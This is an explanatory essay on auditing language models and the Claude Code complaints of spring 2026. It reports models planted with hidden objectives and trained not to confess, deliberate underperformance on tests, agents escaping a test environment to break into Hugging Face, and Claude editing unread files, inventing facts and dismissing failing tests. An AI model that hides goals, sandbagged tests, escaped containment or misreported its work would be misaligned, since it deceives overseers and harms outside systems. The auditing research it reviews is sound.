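Testing one endpoint for changes every hour with Gao and colleagues' method would cost about $146 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced that to 14 cents by using token probabilities. Their program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the servers process many requests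 at once. The program therefore compares the averages of two sets of many requests, then shuffles the results between the sets to see how large a difference chance would produce. In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The team then watched 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, but nobody confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius, two companies that rent out models, said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a model update from a server change. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

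*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that detects changes in a model using only its replies. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's top choice. At the lowest temperature, where a model picks its top choice, most prompts give the same first token every time. When two tokens are nearly tied, the first token varies between requests, and even a tiny change in the weights can make one of them win consistently. The method finds these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It later resends them and checks whether the mix of first tokens has changed. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only replies. The researchers tested it on 131 endpoints.

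A provider that recognised a monitoring prompt could send it to the genuine model and send all other prompts to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with a local authentic copy of the model, using queries designed to avoid recognisable patterns. Other papers try to identify which model is answering. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, and *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often two endpoints choose each available tool when given the same tasks.

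*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates such substitution from drift, in which the provider keeps the same label and considers the model unchanged, but its configuration is no longer the one somebody tested. Drift matters more in most failure investigations, because a shop's chatbot can start misbehaving without anyone having swapped the model. In an ACH matrix, a change detected on the day the complaints began counts against the hypothesis that only complaints rose. It supports both changed weights and a serving fault, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

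### Why the API may not reproduce the app

Researchers usually test models through the API, but most people use them in an app, which adds a hidden system prompt, its own settings, and sometimes memory, filters and tools. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the two for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). They sent identical questions to the app and the API within seconds of each other, repeated each question five times, and turned off memory and, where they could, web search. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API.

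Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the sampling and reasoning settings. This shifted the results in some cases but did not reliably close the gap. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies generally do not reveal which version of a model answers in the app. The remaining gap could therefore come from the prompt, the weights or the serving system.

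Either the API or the app can show worse behaviour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, through the API as in the app, and the app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the app behaved somewhat worse than the API, so outsiders can't correct for the difference by assuming that apps are always safer. When the researchers tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour reversed, so even a result from the right endpoint may go out of date quickly.

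If a failure seen in an app also appears through the API with no system prompt, that is strong evidence that the app's prompt isn't necessary for it. If the failure disappears through the API, that is much weaker evidence that the hidden prompt caused it, because the app's settings, its filters or a different model snapshot could also explain the difference.

### What open weights add

If the shop's chatbot uses an open-weight model, an investigator can download the model file and run it. The file doesn't change, so later tests will use the version that made the false promises, provided the shop's supplier was running that version. If the model makes the false promises equally often on the investigator's own computer, the failure doesn't depend on the supplier's servers. If the false promises stop, the supplier's service is the likely cause, unless the investigator formatted the conversations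 differently or chose different settings. The largest models need more hardware than most people have, so some investigators will have to pay another company to run even an open model.

Open weights also let an investigator compare stages of training, as Parikh did, and change activations, as Jalal-Kamali did. But most makers of open-weight models publish the trained models and not the training records, so a behaviour that first appears after pretraining could still come from example replies or from rewards. Some training methods also blur the distinction between examples and rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of example replies, and the label marking the better reply in each pair works much like a reward.

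When a model's training data is public, investigators can change something and repeat the training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) worked with a version of OLMo 2, a family of models whose makers release their training data and methods. They edited part of the original preference data, for example to favour Italian food, and repeated that stage of training. An investigator could similarly remove suspicious examples and see whether a habit disappears. However, the model had only about a billion weights, and repeating a stage for a large commercial model would cost far more.

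### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers have tested how much access helps by giving investigators a model with a planted fault, called a model organism. In the best-known experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the models that assign rewards, the same kind of fault as in the Claude Haiku 3.5 experiment described earlier. Four teams then looked for the fault without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to the API failed.

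Only one of the four teams had API-only access, and a single random failure would have fallen on that team a quarter of the time. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was also insufficient in a second game, where investigators had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

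*AuditBench* compared tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then trained each model not to confess using one of two methods. This produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run.

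| Tools available to the agent | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that forces the model's opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, and none needed the weights. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped on one of the four kinds of model, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools.

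These results weaken the case that investigators need weights above all, but they don't show that an ordinary API is enough. Some commercial APIs accept only formatted conversations, so an outsider may be unable to make the model continue raw text or write the user's lines. The agent also only had to name a behaviour, not explain it. Extra training caused the behaviour in all 56 models, so the experiment cannot show whether any tool would distinguish a training fault from a bad prompt or a broken server.

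### How the planted fault affects the result

A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They averaged the change in activations and added an exaggerated version of that change to the model's activations while the model wrote about other things. This often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. The method worked less well when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, which suggests that the trace comes partly from training on one subject alone.

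Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to each show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military conversation. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A tool that answers questions about a model's activations still found the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's replies. The tool also had some of its lowest success rates on models that had learned the quirk during a repeat of OLMo's original preference training.

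Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with that tool, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that measures of how realistic a test model is correlate with how easily tools can audit it, but this does not show that realism causes the difference.

The strongest results in Szablewski and colleagues' study generally required a reference model, such as the version from before the quirk was added. An investigator with only the finished weights has no such model. Even when a commercial model's pretrained version is published, it differs from the finished one by all of the later training, not just by one quirk. The study used models with only about a billion weights, so its figures may not apply to large models, but it still gives good reason to distrust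 a success rate measured on one kind of planted fault.

### The dispute over access

Goyal and colleagues explain that companies resist giving outsiders more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal information. Even through an API, researchers have extracted training data, and a competitor can train its own model on the replies. Researchers have also used token probabilities, which make changes to a model easier to detect, to recover the internal dimensions of commercial models and part of their final layer. A company may therefore have a real security reason to withhold these probabilities, even though this makes changes to its models harder to detect.

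Researchers reply that black-box access is inadequate for serious questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that safety filters can hide a model's capabilities and that request limits may prevent statistically significant results. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that access usually depends on the developer's discretion. This creates a conflict of interest if the developer's own training or servers might be to blame for a failure.

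Goyal and colleagues argue that auditors and developers could bargain over data and computing power as well as access, because more of these can sometimes make up for limited access. They trained small programs to perform three kinds of audit with different resources. In one, which estimated whether a classifier treats two groups differently, the number of queries mattered much more than seeing inside the classifier. In another, the programs had to detect whether a developer had secretly reported the answer to a different question. The answers alone were no help there, and seeing the internals helped most.

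Lie detection in four open-weight language models fell between those cases. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer. Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing access. But detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kinds of lies they were trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. An investigator rarely knows in advance what kind of failure to look for, so the lower score is probably the better guide.

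The investigation of a recent breach shows how restrictive the terms of outside access can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not change one part of the set-up and run the model again, which is the most useful test in most of the cases in earlier sections.

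Some useful disclosures would reveal much less than weights or training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version, configuration and retrieved documents produced a particular reply. With such a record, a shop could show that its supplier had changed something on the day the false promises began. The shop still could not tell whether training data or rewards caused them, and a provider that quietly rounds its weights to save money might object to supplying the record.

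## A full example, the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on its public GitHub page. Users had been saying for about a month that the agent had become careless, but most offered only impressions or screenshots. Laurenzo's complaint, issue 42796, included measurements. It drew more than 2,200 reactions, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Three weeks later Anthropic published its own explanation.

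### The measurements

Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's computer. Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on an open-source compiler for AI programs, had 6,852 of these transcripts from 30 January to 1 April. He had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse them and published the result as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The transcripts contained 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 thinking blocks (reasoning the model writes before it acts).

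| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The report linked this decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning. It also estimated that the reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February, and argued that hiding it had kept users from noticing. Between 5 and 12 March, Anthropic stopped sending the reasoning text to users' transcripts, and the share of reasoning blocks without text rose from 1.5% to 100%. The share passed half on 8 March, the day of a separate report that quality had dropped.

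Some of the figures are weaker than they look. The percentages imply that the good period contained only about 16,000 tool calls, or 7% of the total. Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs, which covered most of his earlier work. In the weekly figures, reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first full week of February, before any of the changes that people later blamed. That drop has no known cause, so the ratio is an unreliable baseline.

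Vanik had also written a script to detect phrases such as "should I continue?" that Claude used to stop work early. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then. But he added each phrase after an incident, so the script was probably not running while Claude was behaving well. The lack of earlier detections is therefore weak evidence, as were the missing signs of India's nuclear test.

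The most quoted figure, an 80-fold rise in requests to Anthropic's servers between February and March, is doubtful too. The logs contain 1,498 requests for February. If that is right, each request led to ten or more tool calls in early February but fewer than two in March. The February count is more likely to be incomplete. Vanik had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time to ten or more.

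Even so, the share of edits to unread files rose more than fivefold, and that measure doesn't depend on anyone's mood. Claude Code was behaving differently in these projects, but the cause was still unknown.

### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, answered on GitHub on 6 April and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the March change only hid the reasoning, which saved the time needed to summarise it, and did not affect how much the model reasoned. He suspected that Claude had mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analysed the transcripts.

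Cherny named two other changes to explain the 67% fall. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic made "adaptive thinking" the default, so that the model decides how long to reason on each turn instead of working to a fixed budget. On 3 March (4 March in Anthropic's later account), the company lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. The second change came too late to explain anything in February.

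Vanik's own data support Cherny on the hidden text. Each thinking block carries a long encrypted string, called a signature, which stayed in the transcripts after the text disappeared. In the 7,146 blocks that still had text, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971. Vanik's report therefore used the signatures to estimate the length of the reasoning throughout:

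| Period | Estimated median length of reasoning |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 characters |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 characters |
| From 12 March | 600 characters |

Nearly all of the fall came before Anthropic hid any text. If hiding the text had also shortened the reasoning, the last figure should be well below the one before it, but it is slightly higher.

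However, hiding the text also made the only measure outsiders had less reliable, because nobody outside Anthropic could check whether signature length still tracked reasoning length in the same way after 12 March. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, an analysis of these signatures, reports that they do grow and shrink with how hard the model thinks, which is some reassurance. But McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that Anthropic's API returns a summary of the reasoning, not the reasoning itself. If that was already so in February, Vanik's figure of 2,200 characters refers to the length of a summary.

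Anthropic began hiding the reasoning text a day or two after it lowered the default effort to medium, so users had almost no time to see directly how the change affected the reasoning. The timing looked suspicious, and many concluded that the company had hidden the text to conceal the cut.

Vanik's logs could have given a better test. On 7 March a quarter of his thinking blocks had lost their text, and on 8 March more than half had. Comparing reads per edit in sessions with and without visible reasoning on those days would have held the date, the model and the kind of work roughly constant. The report compared only the weeks before and after, and several other things had changed between those periods.

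### Failures at high effort

Cherny advised users who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting, and Anthropic closed the issue within a day. Laurenzo replied that her team had already tried this, and *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) reports that the team had been running at maximum effort for some time. A new default does not affect people who have overridden it, so it could not explain her logs. In Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, said that he had also set effort to maximum and that Claude still ignored instructions and repeated mistakes.

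A few hours later, Cherny, again writing as bcherny, reported on five transcripts that another user had submitted. He said every request in them had used high effort, but Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off while Anthropic investigated.

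This finding is strong evidence against the effort default as the cause of those failures. It is weaker evidence for adaptive thinking as the cause, because Cherny did not say how many turns without reasoning had gone well. If the model skips reasoning on most easy turns, as adaptive thinking intends, its absence on a failed turn is less surprising. The likelihood ratio depends on how often reasoning was absent in both failed and successful turns, and he gave only the rate for failed turns, from one user's sessions.

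Switching adaptive thinking off had mixed results. One user on Hacker News said it made a huge difference. The user whose transcripts Cherny had read tried it and soon posted more failures. Under Cherny's first post, Vanik wrote that the decline he saw had continued with adaptive thinking off and effort at maximum. He also claimed that Claude had been reasoning at about a tenth of its earlier depth for a month, though his report's estimate was about a quarter.

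During the GitHub exchange, Cherny confirmed when asked that he knew of no other internal change that might be responsible. By then a second fault had been live for at least eleven days. Cherny was probably sincere, since Anthropic had not found the fault yet, but his answer could only rule out changes he already suspected.

### The post-mortem

On 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, which affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

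| Change | Live | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System-prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic had lowered the effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, but most of them stayed on the new default. It reversed the change when users said they preferred the better answers.

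The caching bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Anthropic briefly stores a processed copy of each conversation, called a cache, so that the next request does not have to process everything again. The cache has expired after an hour without activity, so the engineers decided to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. By mistake, the program kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude could still see what it had done but not why, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits unusually quickly.

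The prompt line set Claude a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any harm. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop with the line in place, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Running many tests on many lines will produce some drops by chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be chance. Anthropic added that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so removing it alone may not measure how much it would hurt in a different prompt.

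### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the faults

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't form a pattern, much as with the serving bugs of 2025.

The caching bug was particularly hard to find because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and engineers testing a fix seldom leave a session alone that long. Two unrelated changes also made it harder to find. One was an internal-only experiment with message queues. The other, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. This also suggests that most command-line users never encountered the bug.

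The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several layers of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company later had its models review the same code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. As with the guesses about Claude's Russian replies, a capable model can be an easy source of hypotheses if it has the right material.

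Outside testing did not help much either. Marginlab, an independent tracker, ran Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, still rated its status as "Nominal" when Laurenzo filed her complaint. That rating was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach 13.8 percentage points in a day, 4.8 points over 350 tasks, or 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks to count as statistically significant. A fall of 3 points would therefore go undetected for weeks, and the prompt line was live for only four days. A test that starts a new session for each task would also never trigger a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

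### The matrix

The matrix below puts the hypotheses in rows. In Dhami and colleagues' experiment, fewer people relied only on supporting evidence when they used this layout. A plus means the cause, acting alone, would probably produce the observation, and a minus means it would not. A question mark means the evidence is mixed or missing. The cells that matter most for judging a hypothesis are in bold. The last column gives the date when each cause should have stopped doing harm.

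| Cause | Logs worsen from mid-February | Complaints about Claude Code and related products | API unaffected | No reasoning on failed turns at high effort | Forgetful after an idle hour | Undoing it helped | Predicted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | **−** | + | + | − | − | ? | None, since the text stayed hidden |
| Adaptive thinking | + | + | ? | **+** | − | ? | When the user switches it off |
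| Effort default | − | + | + | **−** | − | **+** | 7 April |
| Caching bug | − | + | + | ? | **+** | ? | 10 April |
| Prompt line | − | + | + | − | − | **+** | 20 April |
| Changed weights | + | + | **−** | ? | − | ? | At a new snapshot |
| Load-based rationing | + | + | ? | + | − | ? | When capacity grows |
| More complaints only | **−** | + | + | − | − | − | None |

The second column of evidence has no diagnosticity because every cause predicts complaints about Claude Code, so Heuer would have the analyst remove it at the fourth step. The API column is more useful because new weights should have affected everyone who used the model, however they reached it. Willison (2026) read the post-mortem the same way and concluded that the models were not to blame.

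That conclusion depends on Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected. Some Hacker News users thought otherwise. One had used Claude since December through a different harness, Pi, and reported the same decline, and another had noticed it in GitHub Copilot. These are impressions, and the Pi user did not say whether he was paying for a subscription or the API. But many such reports with measurements would have been strong evidence against any explanation confined to Claude Code.

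Counting minuses gives a bad answer here because the columns describe more than one failure. The effort default and the prompt line each have three minuses, as many as hidden reasoning, although Anthropic confirmed both as causes. A minus in this matrix means only that a cause cannot be the whole explanation. For example, the prompt line added on 16 April could not have made Claude forgetful in March, but that doesn't show that the line was harmless.

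The analyst can instead look for the smallest set of causes that accounts for every column. Only the caching bug explains the idle sessions, and the prompt line is needed to explain the 3% drop in one test. The effort default also has good evidence, since Anthropic measured a small loss at medium effort and one Hacker News user saw performance recover after changing the setting. These are the three causes in the post-mortem, but they don't explain the February decline or the high-effort failures. Adaptive thinking is the most specific candidate for both.

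When Laurenzo filed her complaint, no outsider knew of the caching bug, and the prompt line had not yet reached users. Someone who filled in the matrix that day could have scored every cell correctly and still missed two of the three confirmed causes.

Nobody seems to have checked the last column, which offered an unusually clean test because none of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April, at least for users who had installed the update. If reads per edit recovered during those days and fell again after 16 April, the post-mortem would explain most of the trouble. If they stayed low, there was another cause. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) was still reporting widespread complaints on 16 April, but people go on complaining for some time after a problem ends. The article also mentions the possibility that users had grown used to what once impressed them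 and had started to notice its flaws. That may explain some of the complaints, but not the growing share of edits to files Claude had not read.

### Rationing by load

Load-based rationing has one minus, tied for the fewest in the matrix, mostly because it is vague. Nobody had said when the rationing began, who it affected or how it worked, so hardly any observation could contradict it.

There were reasons to suspect that Anthropic was reducing quality to cope with demand. Nolan reports that the company had suffered outages and tightened its limits at peak hours, and Orosz raised the same possibility in May in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* (2026). Anthropic denied that it does this.

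The hypothesis's one clear prediction is that reasoning should be shorter at busy times, which Vanik's report tested. From 30 January to 7 March, the estimated median length of reasoning was 553 characters during working hours on the US west coast and 607 outside them. From 8 March, with most of the reasoning hidden, it was 589 during working hours and 485 outside them. If working hours are the busy hours, the later result is the opposite of what rationing predicts. The report nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was adjusting reasoning to load, because the gap between the best and worst hours had grown from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold.

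That larger gap depends on two hours with very little data. The best hour, 1 a.m., had 13 thinking blocks, and the next best, 6 a.m., had 50. Without those two hours, the gap is 2.6-fold, the same as before. The two worst hours, 7 p.m. and 9 p.m., had more than 1,000 blocks each and may well be busy times, but an hour can also look bad because of the kind of work one team does then. The hourly pattern is poor evidence for rationing, but it does not rule rationing out.

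Some of the argument was about motive. Medium effort and adaptive thinking both use less computing power, and Cherny gave efficiency as one reason for the lower effort. A shortage of chips could have made those savings attractive even if no system cut reasoning at busy hours. The shortage would then explain why Anthropic changed the setting, and the setting would explain why Claude got worse, so the two should not count as competing hypotheses.

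### The February decline

None of the three causes in the post-mortem can explain the estimated 67% fall in reasoning, because the fall had happened by late February and the earliest cause dates from 4 March. Adaptive thinking is the best candidate, because Anthropic introduced it on 9 February, Cherny offered it as an explanation, and the transcripts he read contained turns with no reasoning.

The post-mortem does not mention it. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's running analysis of the incident, treats this as a sign that its earlier account was wrong. It suggests that the failures Cherny saw may have come from the caching bug or the lower effort, or that his first guess did not hold up on further investigation. The caching bug might explain some failures in early April, but it began a month after the February decline. The lower default cannot explain sessions that were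 already using high effort. That leaves the possibility that Cherny's guess was wrong, which outsiders cannot check.

Anthropic's silence about adaptive thinking is only weak evidence against it as a cause of the complaints. The post-mortem covers reports that the company began investigating in March, and Anthropic may consider adaptive thinking part of how Opus 4.6 is meant to work rather than a fault to fix. Shorter reasoning is also not necessarily a failure. A model that stops reasoning about easy steps will have a lower median reasoning length even if its work is as good as before. Its work suffers when it also skips reasoning on hard steps, but the median can't distinguish these two cases.

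The same analysis also abandoned another finding too easily. Sean Swanson, a user, had examined 119,866 requests and found that from 6 March Claude Code stored most of its cache for five minutes instead of an hour, which could make subscribers use up their limits sooner. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the change was deliberate. After the post-mortem, *Thinking Depth Regression* concluded that the caching bug was the real explanation. But the bug began on 26 March, almost three weeks after the change Swanson measured. Both could have used up people's limits, so finding the bug did not rule out the earlier change as another cause.

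The switch to a new model is a rival explanation to adaptive thinking, and nobody in the dispute seems to have examined it closely. Adaptive thinking arrived with Opus 4.6, so users got new weights and a new way of reasoning together. Vanik's baseline ends on 8 February, the day before Cherny's date for the change, and at least some of those earlier sessions probably ran on the previous model. His report does not separate its figures by model. The post-mortem's evidence against changed weights concerns the complaints of March and April, and does not show whether Opus 4.6 reads fewer files than its predecessor did. One commenter on Hacker News recalled that Opus 4.5 had been less inclined to dismiss failing tests as somebody else's problem.

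Vanik's heavier use of Claude is a less likely explanation, because he expanded it in March, after reads per edit had already dropped from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. The small baseline is a more serious problem. If the work in the first days of February needed unusually careful reading, part of the decline would have occurred without any change to Claude.

An investigator could still separate these explanations, because users can turn off adaptive thinking in Claude Code and their projects' version histories preserve the code as it stood in early February. The investigator could give Opus 4.6 the same 50 tasks several times each with adaptive thinking on and off, and also run them on Opus 4.5 while that model remains available. If Opus 4.6 went back to reading before editing when adaptive thinking was off, adaptive thinking would be the main cause. If Opus 4.6 read too little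 either way and Opus 4.5 did not, the difference would lie in the weights. If all three behaved alike, the February decline probably came from the work Vanik was doing, or from a part of Claude Code that had changed since.
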